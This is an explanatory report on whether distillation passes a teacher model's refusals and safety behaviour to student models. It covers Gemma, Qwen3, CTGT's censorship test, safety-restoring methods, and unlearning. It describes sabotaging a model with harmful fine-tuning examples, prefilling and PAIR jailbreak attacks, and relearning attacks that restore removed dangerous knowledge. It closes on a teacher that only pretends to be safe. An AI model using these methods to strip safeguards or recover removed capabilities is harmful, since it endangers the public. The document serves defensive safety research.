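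In post-training, the Gemma 3 team distilled from a large instruction-tuned teacher, which it again doesn't name. Such a teacher has already learned to refuse, so the student could copy its refusals if any prompts called for them. The team doesn't disclose how many of the distillation prompts were harmful. It then used reinforcement learning with rewards for several abilities and for reducing harm. It also mentions fine-tuning and RLHF to steer the models away from undesirable behaviour.

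Google also used logits when compressing the finished models. Storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the largest Gemma 3 model from 54 gigabytes to about 14, but the rounding damages it slightly. To repair this, the team trained each compressed model for about 5,000 steps to match the uncompressed version's probabilities, on data resembling both pretraining and post-training. Refusals are probably easiest to preserve in this case, because the student starts as a near-copy of its teacher and already has them.

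### Gemma 4

Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4's pretraining and post-training as "similar" to Gemma 3's. The main addition to post-training is a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the technical report, published in July 2026, Google doesn't mention distillation or a teacher. It probably continued to distil its models, since it had done so for two generations and describes no replacement. But an outsider can't tell which of the five Gemma 4 models had a teacher, or whether any of them learned to think by copying a larger model's reasoning. If any did, the reasoning they copied may have included reasons for refusing requests.

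### Gemini, Llama and Qwen3

Google also distils some of its commercial models. Citing Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, Toner told the Senate committee that the company's fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models come from larger Gemini models. The Gemma 2 team says Google used distillation in Gemini 1.5. These models and the two small Llama 3.2 models that Meta distilled all had teachers, but whether they could have copied refusals also depends on the training stage and the prompts used for distillation.

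Alibaba describes its small models more clearly in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). In post-training, it distilled six of them, ranging from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, from either Qwen3-32B or the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B.

In the first phase, output imitation, the students trained on answers the teachers had written with and without visible reasoning. This taught them basic reasoning and how to switch between the two modes. In the second phase, each student answered prompts in one of the two modes and was trained by on-policy distillation with a KL loss.

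The first phase could pass on refusals as text, and the second as corrections to the student's own attempts. But Alibaba says the process is meant to improve performance and control over the reasoning mode. It says only that it sampled the prompts, not what share of them were harmful.

Before Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on o1-mini's answers, the models' developers had already trained both by distillation. The models' low rates of harmful compliance before the experiment may therefore partly reflect caution copied from earlier teachers. The later increases in harmful compliance could mean that the second round of distillation erased some of that caution, though Gemma's original caution could also have come from RLHF.

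### Small models beside their larger siblings

The Gemma 2 team published the most detailed safety results by size.

| Test | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety compared with GPT-4o (higher is better) | 57.5% | 57.8% | 55.0% |
| Toxicity on ToxiGen (lower is better) | 48.3 | 39.3 | 38.4 |
| Toxicity on RealToxicity (lower is better) | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| BBQ, when the text doesn't give the answer (higher is better) | 83.2 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
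| BBQ, when the text gives the answer (higher is better) | 69.3 | 82.7 | 86.9 |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 43.7 | 50.3 | 51.6 |

In the first test, human raters compared each model's answers to safety prompts with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and a tie counted as half a win. The three Gemma models scored about the same. Successful inheritance could explain this, but so could the similar post-training, including RLHF, that all three had been through. An older Google model, Gemma 1.1 7B, scored lower, at 42.8%. Distillation may have contributed to the improvement, but Google had also changed the architecture, the training data and the reward model.

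The ToxiGen results suggest the opposite, because the smallest model did clearly worse than the larger models in its family. It also did worse than the older 2.5-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1, which scored 29.6. On RealToxicity, the smallest model did slightly better than the largest.

BBQ tests social bias by asking questions about people in a short text. When the text doesn't contain the answer, the model should decline to guess. The smallest Gemma 2 model did this nearly as well as the largest, but it did much worse when the text contained the answer. The small model may be too cautious, which could happen if a student copies a teacher's hedges without learning when to use them, or it may be worse at reading.

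Google has already trained the kind of model pair that could separate these explanations. The two trial models had the same size and number of training tokens, but only one learned from a teacher. Google published each model's average score on three benchmarks. Giving such a pair identical post-training and then comparing their harmful compliance and over-refusal would show what distillation in pretraining contributes to safety. Measuring the effect of distillation in post-training would require a second pair, with and without a teacher at that stage.

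Google's later reports give less detail. For Gemma 3, human raters judged answers to many adversarial requests, and the team describes the rate of violations as low overall but gives no figure for each model size. The team also limited its tests for extreme risks, explaining that testing a more capable model thoroughly "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones". This is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, since a small model rarely has more of it than a larger model from the same family. It's a poor guide to refusals, because a small model may have enough knowledge to cause harm and still be worse at recognising a harmful request.

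Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without external filters, so its claims are about the weights themselves. It reports "minimal policy violations" for every model size and few unjustified refusals, but it gives no rates. Readers therefore can't tell whether the smallest model, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, is as cautious as the 31-billion-parameter model.

### Outsiders with an open-weight teacher

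Outsiders who download an open-weight model have the same access to its logits as its developer, but they usually lack the developer's other tools, such as its collection of safety prompts, its RLHF reward models and any filters it runs on its own service.

An outsider who wants to preserve refusals can partly make up for this by giving the teacher harmful requests from public collections, since its logits show how likely it is to refuse each one. But few outsiders take a teacher's logits for this purpose.

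The model card *proof-pilot deploy bundle (private)*, on Hugging Face, describes a typical example: students of 7 and 32 billion parameters built on the architecture of OLMo 3, an open American model. The developers gave the students the 129,280-entry vocabulary of DeepSeek V4 Flash so that they could compare the teacher's and students' probabilities token by token. They trained both students off-policy on soft labels, then trained the larger one on-policy with V4 Flash as its teacher. The larger student scored 4.48 out of 7 on a test of mathematical proofs, which V4 Flash also graded. The developers had more access to their teacher than any customer of a closed model has, but they used it to teach mathematics.

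Owners also have the advantage of keeping earlier versions of their models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that compares a teacher before and after reinforcement learning and trains the student on the change. It resembles the method of Cao and colleagues, which copies the effect of fine-tuning. Here, though, the student generates the text it is trained on, and the teacher can be smaller than the student. If reinforcement learning had taught the teacher to refuse, a developer might be able to pass on that change without the teacher's weaker abilities. Outsiders can try this only if the teacher's developer has also published the earlier version.

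### CTGT's finance models

In July 2026 CTGT, an American company that studies the inner workings of AI models, published an experiment on whether a student inherits its teacher's selective answering. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, avoids or slants answers to some questions that are politically sensitive in China. CTGT trained the student, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, on a finance task. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, the company's account posted by cgorlla, reports that the behaviour did not transfer.

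To distinguish reluctance to discuss sensitive subjects involving China from a general reluctance to discuss anything sensitive, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about somewhere else. One pair matched the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human ratings (correlation 0.948). CTGT ran DeepSeek's model on its own hardware after a commercial service blocked some of the prompts, so the teacher's behaviour came from its weights, not from the service's filter.

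On the main political questions, the teacher's scores differed by 45 points between the Chinese and non-Chinese halves of the pairs. Distillation changed no student's gap by more than one point. This is stronger evidence against transfer than a statistically non-significant result alone, because even a small part of the teacher's gap would have been visible in the students.

The experiment probably didn't test logit distillation from DeepSeek, although the loss was a reverse KL. CTGT's method inserts a hint at the point where the student makes a reasoning mistake, then trains the student on the corrected continuation over the next 100 tokens. The post doesn't specify whose probabilities the student was matching. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes the training data as DeepSeek's outputs. Penligent, a technology vendor, mentions another version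 in which the student wrote its own hints.

Together, these accounts suggest that DeepSeek supplied the text of the hints, and that the KL loss compared the student's predictions with and without a hint. This would also avoid the mismatch between DeepSeek's and GPT-OSS's vocabularies. If so, the student never saw DeepSeek's probabilities, and the experiment belongs with output imitation even though its loss is typical of logit distillation.

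Several other features made transfer unlikely. The finance prompts contained nothing sensitive about China, and several readers of the post objected that this made the result obvious. Cgorlla replied that CTGT had expected it but wanted data from a realistic task, since most companies distil for narrow purposes. The teacher and student also came from different developers and didn't share a starting model. The training set was small too; one reader quoted CTGT's write-up as listing 176 on-policy training examples, which at 100 tokens each would give the student only 17,600 positions to learn from.

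CTGT also has a commercial interest in the result. It works on AI for high-risk and regulated uses, and customers in those fields may worry about models with a Chinese teacher. Semafor reports that the findings could help American companies make the case for using or distilling cheaper Chinese models. The finance model that CTGT chose to ship was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that learned from itself, so the product doesn't depend directly on the result. CTGT has published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so other researchers can check the work.

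The experiment with GPT-OSS doesn't fully support Semafor's headline. The American student didn't have DeepSeek's habit of selective answering before distillation, so there was no habit to undo. CTGT's paired questions also didn't measure whether GPT-OSS still refused harmful requests after the finance training, although training on harmless text can erode such refusals. CTGT plans to repeat the test with a Chinese teacher and a student from a Chinese family such as Qwen, where it thinks transfer is more likely.

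## Experiments that compare the two methods or use logits to teach safety

An anonymous study reported that logits damaged safety even more than text did. Until then, Zhang and colleagues had expected logits to preserve safety better, as a developer reasonably might. In 2026, however, three groups of researchers used a teacher's probabilities to restore or strengthen refusals. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the students had very different things to copy.

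### A report that logits do more damage

The discouraging result comes from *To distill or not to distill: Knowledge transfer undermines safety of LLMs*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. According to Zhang and colleagues, who describe the paper as still under review, its main finding is that distilling from either text or logits can make a student less safe, but logit methods do more harm, by "+50% compared to black box".

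The summary doesn't name the models, the training prompts or the safety test, and the 50% is ambiguous. If output imitation raised a student's harmful-compliance rate from 10% to 20%, the figure could mean that logit distillation raised it to 25% (a 50% larger increase), 30% (a 50% higher final rate) or 70% (a final rate 50 percentage points higher). The claim is also second-hand, and the paper it comes from had not passed peer review when Zhang and colleagues cited it.

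According to the same summary, the submission proposes two causes. One is that logit distillation sharply increases the student's epistemic uncertainty about individual tokens in safety tests. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what a model has learned, unlike the uncertainty that arises when a sentence has several equally good continuations. Forward KL might be partly responsible, since it tends to make a small student spread its probability over too many tokens. For example, if the student's chance of refusing a request falls from 90% to 60%, it will comply much more often.

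The other proposed cause is semantic drift, a change in what the student's answers mean. Zhang and colleagues call the patterns of drift counterintuitive but don't describe them. Drift could happen when a student gets closer to its teacher on the average token but gets a few decisive tokens wrong. For example, dropping the word "not" from a long answer barely affects the average loss but can reverse the advice.

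Both might be effects of lost safety training rather than causes of it. A student that has lost some of its refusals will be less certain about refusing, and its answers will differ in meaning. Greedy decoding would help distinguish lower certainty from a changed preference, because a student that still gives refusal a 60% chance would then refuse every time. If it complies even then, its preference has changed.

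When logit distillation failed in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, students stated wrong facts too confidently, which is nearly the opposite of increased uncertainty. The experiments measured accuracy, not safety, so both findings could be right, but increased uncertainty can't explain every failure of logit distillation.

### Harmless tasks with a teacher's probabilities

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* provides figures that bear more directly on the question. Each of its small Llama, Gemma and Qwen students learned to follow harmless instructions with the help of a larger model from its own family, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The loss gave equal weight to the reference answers in the dataset and to the teacher's probabilities:

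loss = ½ × [−log q(y)] + ½ × KL(p ‖ q)

Here y is the next token of the reference answer, p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. The researchers also trained students on the reference answers alone, and those runs showed how harmless text can erode refusals without a teacher. Comparing the two groups of students shows what a teacher's probabilities add to ordinary fine-tuning, but not how logit distillation compares with output imitation, because no student trained only on answers the teacher wrote.

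The table gives harmful-compliance rates for training in the usual chat template.

| Student and test | Before training | Reference answers only | With forward KL | With reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 26.6% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 29.4% |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 30.3% |
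| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 40.0% |

Every kind of training made every student less safe, but adding the teacher's probabilities had no consistent effect. Compared with training on the reference answers alone, adding forward KL reduced safety more in three rows and slightly less in the other three. Reverse KL split the same way, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench it made the loss of safety about 12 points smaller. These figures are hard to reconcile with a general rule that logits are 50% worse.

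The largest increase, for Llama with forward KL, may also be partly due to chance. Without the chat template, the same method gave a HarmBench rate of 29.8%, compared with 12.2% for reference answers alone, 12.6% for reverse KL, and 12.5% for forward and reverse KL combined. The rate fell to 23.1% when half the examples used the template, even though the template otherwise tends to do harm. The researchers averaged their SORRY-Bench results over three random seeds but give only one figure for each HarmBench result, so one unlucky run could have affected the comparison.

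They also varied the template separately for teacher and student. The student's SORRY-Bench rate was 51.4% when both Gemma models received their text in the chat template, 18.3% when only the student did, and 16.9% when only the teacher did. The study concludes that the student's template matters most, but these rates suggest that the combination does. They also suggest that giving the teacher plain text can protect the student, because half the training loss still came from reference answers in the chat template, which had raised the rate to 53.2% on their own. However, the study doesn't report how well the students with mismatched templates learned the task, so their rates may be lower because they changed less in training.

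Forward-KL training with the template damaged the models' refusal direction, the pattern of activations on which refusals largely depend. Its cosine similarity to the original direction fell to between 0.53 and 0.75, where 1 means no change. Without the template, it stayed at 0.97 or higher. The researchers then added the original direction back into the students trained without the template. This lowered their compliance rates on 40 harmful prompts from 7.5–15% to 0–5%, so the direction does influence refusals. But the Llama student with the suspicious rate of 29.8% had a similarity of 0.97. Either that rate is unreliable or a model can lose many refusals while its refusal direction barely changes.

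### Where a cautious teacher comes from

Researchers who want to teach refusal need a teacher that refuses. Three recent methods make one out of the student's own model.

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, consider an attacker who sabotages a model by training it on a useful skill, such as turning questions into SQL database queries, with 1,500 harmful examples mixed in. The developer wants to restore the model's refusals without losing the SQL skill, and still has a copy of the model from before the attack. Their method, ROPD, uses both versions as teachers. The student matches the original model on harmful prompts and the sabotaged model, which does SQL well, on SQL prompts.

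*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OPSA, a method that doesn't need an earlier, safer version of the model. The teacher is a copy of the student with an extra instruction in its prompt that encourages it to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. The student's prompt contains only the request. As in deliberative alignment, the student learns behaviour that the teacher produces with guidance in its prompt, but it learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its written reasoning.

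Fu and colleagues compared 30 candidate instructions before training, because a weak instruction would give the student nothing to learn. For each one, they measured the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which adding the instruction changed the teacher's answer from unsafe to safe. They used the instruction with the highest rate.

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) change the teacher's activations. They compare the model's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find the refusal direction, then add it at one layer for every token. The altered model refuses even harmless requests, but it gives a strong and steady refusal signal. The student writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts and is trained to match the altered model's probabilities on those answers.

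The teacher can also be a chat model together with its external safeguard. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) distils safety from guard models, which are separate models that check for harmful content, into a soft prompt, a short series of trained vectors placed before the user's text. The chat model's own weights stay fixed. The paper uses KL and a related measure, total variation, as losses, and reports better results than with LoRA. The soft prompt adds less than 1% to memory use and less than 10% to computation, so a phone could run it where a second model might not fit. The safety disposition is not in the model's original weights, so anyone who removes the vectors also removes the protection.

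### Which probabilities the student matches

ROPD keeps the K most likely tokens at each position and treats all the others as one:

loss = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) + p_rest log(p_rest / q_rest)

The sum runs over the teacher's K most likely tokens, and p_rest and q_rest are the total probabilities that the teacher and student give to all other tokens.

If the remainder were left out, compliance could vanish from the target. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, keeping only the top two and rescaling them would give 0.909 and 0.091, leaving nothing for the third. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that storing only the top probabilities gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution. Guo and colleagues' extra term corrects the total but doesn't specify how the remainder is divided among the unlikely tokens. In their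 tests of the two teachers' roles, Guo and colleagues used K = 50, which is enough to include most plausible ways of starting an answer.

SafeSteer matches far less of the distribution. The altered teacher writes refusals to harmless instructions, and at each position the researchers find the tokens whose log-probabilities it has raised most above the original model's. Each of those tokens gets a vote, and the 50 tokens with the most votes form the list S. Voting keeps a few extreme differences from dominating the choice. Training then uses reverse KL on those tokens only:

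loss = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ), for tokens i in S

This leaves other words alone, which should help the student keep its general abilities. But without a term for the remaining probability, the formula is no longer a true KL divergence, and matching the teacher doesn't minimise it. The derivative for each token is log(qᵢ/pᵢ) + 1, which is zero when qᵢ is pᵢ/e, or about 37% of the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives 0.90 to a refusing token, the loss is lowest when the student gives it about 0.33 and puts the rest on tokens outside the list. Training would raise the student's probability for that token if it started at 0.01, but lower it if it started at 0.60. The released method may handle this in a way the formula doesn't show, and average harmful compliance fell for all four models that Li and colleagues trained. If the formula is accurate, though, the student's probabilities for refusing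 tokens end up well below the teacher's, which may be useful when the teacher refuses everything.

OPSA uses an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL at every position of the student's answer, but most of the correction falls near the beginning. On 500 harmful examples, the gap between the instructed teacher and the original Qwen3-0.6B was greatest in the first ten tokens and had shrunk after about 30. The gap was especially large for words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", and for heading markers. Fine-tuning on written answers gives every token equal weight, including hundreds that come after the point where the model complies or refuses. Fu and colleagues argue that this dilutes the safety training and disturbs other abilities.

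### How these methods compare with training on text

Fu and colleagues ran the closest comparison. They trained five reasoning models in three ways, using prompts from one dataset, SafeChain. In the first, the students learned from safe worked answers by the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 model. In the second, called ThinkSafe, each student wrote its own answers under an instruction to refuse harmful requests, then trained on the answers that passed a safety filter. The third was OPSA. The figures are average harmful-compliance rates on three tests.

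| Student | Before | Another model's text | Its own filtered text | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 46.7% | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 40.5% | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% | 51.1% | 42.0% | 32.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% | 34.4% | 10.0% | 8.8% |

OPSA did better than ThinkSafe for four of the five students, but most of the improvement came from choosing better training text. Across the five, the rate averaged 41.3% with the other model's answers, 17.2% with the students' own filtered answers and 12.5% with OPSA. A developer without logits could therefore get most of the benefit, at least when the student can already write acceptable refusals.

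OPSA also preserved other abilities better, with its students averaging three points more than ThinkSafe's on five tests of mathematics, science and coding. Over-refusal rose from under 1% before training to an average of 9.9% with ThinkSafe and 7.0% with OPSA. Qwen3-1.7B was the only student that over-refused more with OPSA (11.9%) than with ThinkSafe (4.6%). It also showed OPSA's most impressive drop in harmful compliance, some of which may just reflect a greater readiness to refuse.

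OPSA's advantage was clearest against prefilling, an attack that supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Correcting a student's own bad starts ought to help here. The attack succeeded against R1-Distill-1.5B 14.3% of the time after ThinkSafe training and 3.6% of the time after OPSA training. It never succeeded against the two larger Qwen models trained with OPSA. OPSA was less effective against PAIR, in which another model keeps revising the harmful request in response to the target's answers. Three of the five OPSA students did worse on that attack than their ThinkSafe counterparts.

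Guo and colleagues compared ROPD with four ways of repairing a sabotaged model. Soft-SFT, the one most like ordinary training on text, is a form of fine-tuning that weights tokens differently so that refusals don't depend only on the first few words. In the results below, the attacker, the developer and the tester all used the model's standard chat template. The SQL score is the share of queries that exactly matched the correct one.

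| Model | Original harmful compliance | After sabotage | After soft-SFT | After ROPD | SQL: soft-SFT / ROPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7% | 62.1% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 35.8% / 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 61.6% | 30.3% | 7.9% | 64.2% / 69.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4% | 63.3% | 28.7% | 5.3% | 63.4% / 68.9% |

ROPD came close to the original refusal rates and kept the SQL skill. However, the researchers ran soft-SFT with the settings from the soft-SFT paper, so the two methods differ in data and weighting as well as in whether they use a teacher's probabilities. Training a third student on answers sampled from the original model would have isolated the effect of the logits.

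ROPD's students also seem to have copied their teacher's weaknesses. With a plain format in place of the chat template, the repaired Llama model complied with 19.7% of harmful requests, and its teacher, the original Llama model, complied with 18.6%. Guo and colleagues treat the student's result as a sign that the repair depends on the format, which is true, but the student had returned almost exactly to its teacher's behaviour in both formats. Its weights came from that teacher before the attack, so it may have had little to relearn.

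SafeSteer is compared mostly with methods that train on preferences between answers or limit how far training may change the model. None of the published baselines is a student trained on the altered teacher's written refusals. Across seven safety tests, SafeSteer reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of harmful compliance from 4.6% to about 1.5%, while the best competing method reduced it to 3.8%. Llama 3 8B's rate fell only from 3.75% to 3.54% with SafeSteer, while one competing method lowered it to 2.5%. SafeSteer's main advantage is that it needs only 100 harmful prompts.

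The students didn't adopt the teacher's habit of refusing everything. On AlpacaEval, a test of following ordinary instructions, Qwen2.5-7B's answers beat those of a weaker reference model 94.0% of the time, compared with 96.0% before training. The student had trained only on harmful prompts, so the teacher's refusals of harmless ones were never training targets. Scores on ordinary instructions are weak evidence about over-refusal, though.

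### Why the results differ

The training prompts account for much of the difference. A teacher has almost no reason to refuse harmless instructions, whereas ROPD, OPSA and SafeSteer all train on harmful requests. But harmful prompts alone don't guarantee that safety transfers, as the results for o1-mini's students showed.

The prompts also help explain why using the chat template weakens safety in one experiment and improves it in another. With ROPD, 1,500 examples in the chat template cut the Llama model's harmful compliance from 62.1% to 2.4%. In a plain format, the same number of examples cut it only to 35.6%, and 6,500 examples cut it to 26.0%. Chat training probably ties a model's refusal behavior to the template's markers, so further training inside the template changes that behavior most. The model then refuses less if all the examples are helpful answers and more if they include refusals.

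The teacher's own safety also matters, and the best evidence comes from Fu and colleagues. They trained three models with instructions whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%, and in every model a higher flip rate led to a safer student. They tried only three instructions per model, so a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in six for a single model, but much less often for all three.

The teachers' safety is less clear in the experiment with harmless instructions, because the study's results include teachers that were themselves fine-tuned on the task. In a separate test, fine-tuning in the chat template raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's SORRY-Bench rate from 12.1% to 46.4%. If a teacher fine-tuned this way trained the small Gemma student, some of the student's 51.4% rate could come from imitating the teacher. Imitation can't explain all of it, since the student did just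 as badly with no teacher.

A student's starting point limits how much it can gain or lose. The students that trained on harmless instructions began with HarmBench rates of 12% to 18%, so they could become much less cautious. The sabotaged models began above 60%, and OPSA's students between 27% and 73% on average, so almost any exposure to refusals could help them. SafeSteer's students were already cautious and still improved, though Llama 3 8B gained very little.

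On-policy training doesn't seem to be necessary. Despite the title of Guo and colleagues' paper, ROPD's published algorithm computes the loss on stored examples and never has the student write an answer. OPSA and SafeSteer do train on the student's own text. OPSA differs from ThinkSafe in that respect, in using probabilities, and in the instruction its teacher receives. Training a student on ThinkSafe's saved answers with the teacher's probabilities at each token would show which of these differences matters.

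Another difference, which may matter most for claims about inheritance, is that the teacher in ROPD, OPSA and SafeSteer is a version of the student, with the same size and vocabulary and many of the same behaviors. The student can already refuse and only has to do so more reliably. Success under these conditions doesn't show that a smaller model will learn caution from a large model's logits, because the smaller model may be unable to make the same distinctions.

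An experimenter could test that by using one large, cautious teacher to train three copies of a small student on the same set of harmful and harmless prompts. One copy would learn from the teacher's sampled answers, one from the teacher's probabilities at each token of those answers, and one from the teacher's probabilities for answers the student wrote. If the anonymous ICLR submission contains a comparison like this, it is more relevant than any of the successful repairs, and its 50% figure should be checked carefully.

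### What one sample does to uncertainty

Distillation can lose a teacher's uncertainty without changing the refusal rate, so counting refusals can miss the loss. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) traces uncertainty through three stages: the teacher may answer the same question differently each time, the student's training depends partly on random starting values, and the student may also sample its answers at random. Training on one sampled answer per question hides the variation in the teacher's answers, and the paper warns of real consequences in law, medicine and finance.

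Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the teacher answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. Logits give the student these probabilities directly. If the student is instead trained on one sampled answer, it gets the lowest loss by giving that answer a probability of 100%, so it has a 70% chance of learning a confident "yes" and a 30% chance of learning a confident "no". Five samples would give a better target, but the share of "yes" answers would still have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, and "no" would be in the majority 16% of the time.

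Training on many similar questions reduces this problem, but several passes over a small dataset make the student more likely to memorise the particular answer given for each question.

Output imitation can pass on uncertainty that appears in the teacher's text. If the teacher writes that it isn't sure and recommends asking a pharmacist, the student can learn to write the same thing from a single answer, as long as the developer doesn't filter out hesitant replies. Written uncertainty is more useful than probabilities to users who see only the text.

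Training on logits can also teach a student to express less uncertainty. In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. Kim, Luo and colleagues, in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that this can make a model's mathematical reasoning shorter but less accurate. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the model expressing less uncertainty. A teacher with a lot of information about a problem has little need to write "wait, let me check that", and the student learns to leave out such remarks even though it lacks that information.

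OPSA also gives its teacher text that the student can't see, but this text is an instruction about how to behave, not a solution to the problem. It may therefore do less harm to the student's ability to express uncertainty. The scores for harmful compliance, over-refusal and reasoning don't show whether this is true, because a student could do well on all three and still be wrong far more often than its stated confidence implies.

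## Traits that transfer unseen and capabilities that stay behind

Testing a student model's answers doesn't always reveal what it learned. A student that seems to lack a dangerous skill may recover it after a little more training, and one trained only on harmless text may still have picked up its teacher's willingness to help with harmful requests. Both outcomes depend on the student's starting weights as well as the training signal.

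### Removing a capability with a new student

Developers sometimes try to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, such as how to culture a pathogen. The usual methods, known as unlearning, fine-tune the model until it performs badly on the subject. The knowledge tends to survive in the weights, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can restore it in a few steps. Researchers call this a relearning attack and use it to test whether a capability is gone.

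Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, treating Korean as the dangerous capability. They also trained an "oracle" on the English alone. They then used the KL loss to make the bilingual model match the oracle's probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. They also trained a third model from random weights to match the oracle in the same way, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same pattern when multiplication and division were the forbidden skills. Two models can therefore give nearly the same probabilities but differ in how quickly they learn a forbidden skill when fine-tuned.

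A real developer has no oracle, because making one would mean filtering all the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues' practical method uses an unlearned model instead:

1. The developer fine-tunes the original model with an ordinary unlearning method. One such method trains it to give every token an equal probability on Korean text while keeping its English intact.
2. The developer creates a student with the same architecture and random weights.
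3. The student trains on unlabelled pretraining text, including Korean text, with forward KL to the unlearned model's full probabilities.

Lee and colleagues attacked each model with 500 steps of fine-tuning at each of ten learning rates and used the attacker's best result. The students resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models they were trained to copy, and in some cases nearly as well as a model that had never been trained on the forbidden data. The developer needs to label less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

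This works partly because the unlearned teacher's probabilities gave the student almost no information about Korean, even though the student was reading Korean documents. The teacher's loss on Korean text had risen from 3.5 to 12.4, almost exactly the loss from guessing at random among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. If the student had trained on the actual next tokens of those documents, it would have learned Korean. Text written by the unlearned model would probably have been safe too, since it would contain no usable Korean, but the experiments used only full probabilities.

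A student that already knows Korean can match the teacher by suppressing its own Korean output while keeping the knowledge. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), a personal account, Lee argues that the same weights support many abilities at once, so unlearning one ability rarely removes the structure behind it. Fine-tuning then only has to reconnect that structure to restore the ability.

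Most outsiders who copy a commercial model start from a pretrained student. If a developer has left certain biology knowledge out of a teacher, and a rival trains an existing model on the teacher's answers, the rival's model will probably keep whatever biology knowledge it already had.

### What it costs and what can leak

Starting from random weights is expensive. In these experiments, the student trained for as many steps as the original model's pretraining had taken. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it. If θ stands for its weights and N for random noise, the student begins with:

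starting weights = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here α sets how much of the old model is lost, and β sets the size of the noise. The student then trains on the unlearned model's probabilities until it recovers 95% of its performance on the permitted tasks. More damage makes the student more resistant to relearning but takes longer to repair.

At its strongest, this method, called UNDO, matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. Lee and colleagues measure compute in training steps, which leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. In the discussion under their Alignment Forum post on *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the researchers said that getting half that resistance takes about 30% of the compute, which a commenter called "brutally expensive".

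Results on a real model were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model lost about 5 points on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. With more damage the model didn't recover, and at α = 0.6 it scored 25%, which is chance on MMLU's four-option questions. The researchers had enough compute for only 300 million tokens of repair, or 0.015% of the model's original training data, and they expect companies with more compute to do better.

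Full probabilities can also leak what the developer wanted to remove. When the researchers made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled its logits into a new student, the student was still vulnerable to relearning. Their post illustrates a related leak with a company that has two data centres, one in a secret location. A developer deletes every sentence that mentions the secret data centre but keeps a sentence that names the other's location. If the teacher has learned both locations, it will give the secret one a high probability at that point in the sentence. A student trained on the teacher's logits will therefore learn both locations, while one trained on the sentence's words will learn only the public one.

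A developer can search text for a forbidden name, but to find it in the logits, they must look beyond the most likely token at each position. Using logit distillation to remove a capability therefore carries a risk that training on clean text doesn't. It works only if the teacher's probabilities, and not just its most likely answers, no longer contain the information.

### A conjecture about alignment

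Members of the team have conjectured that good behaviour might transfer similarly. A pretrained model may be able to play many characters, including malicious ones, and safety training selects one of them. A student that learned only from the selected character might never acquire the others, so its refusals could be harder to undo than its teacher's. The researchers consider their results weak evidence for this and are less sure about hidden goals.

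In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee suggests that if a teacher model were only pretending to be safe, a new student might learn the pretended behaviour as its real behaviour, because its weights would be trained only on the teacher's outputs.

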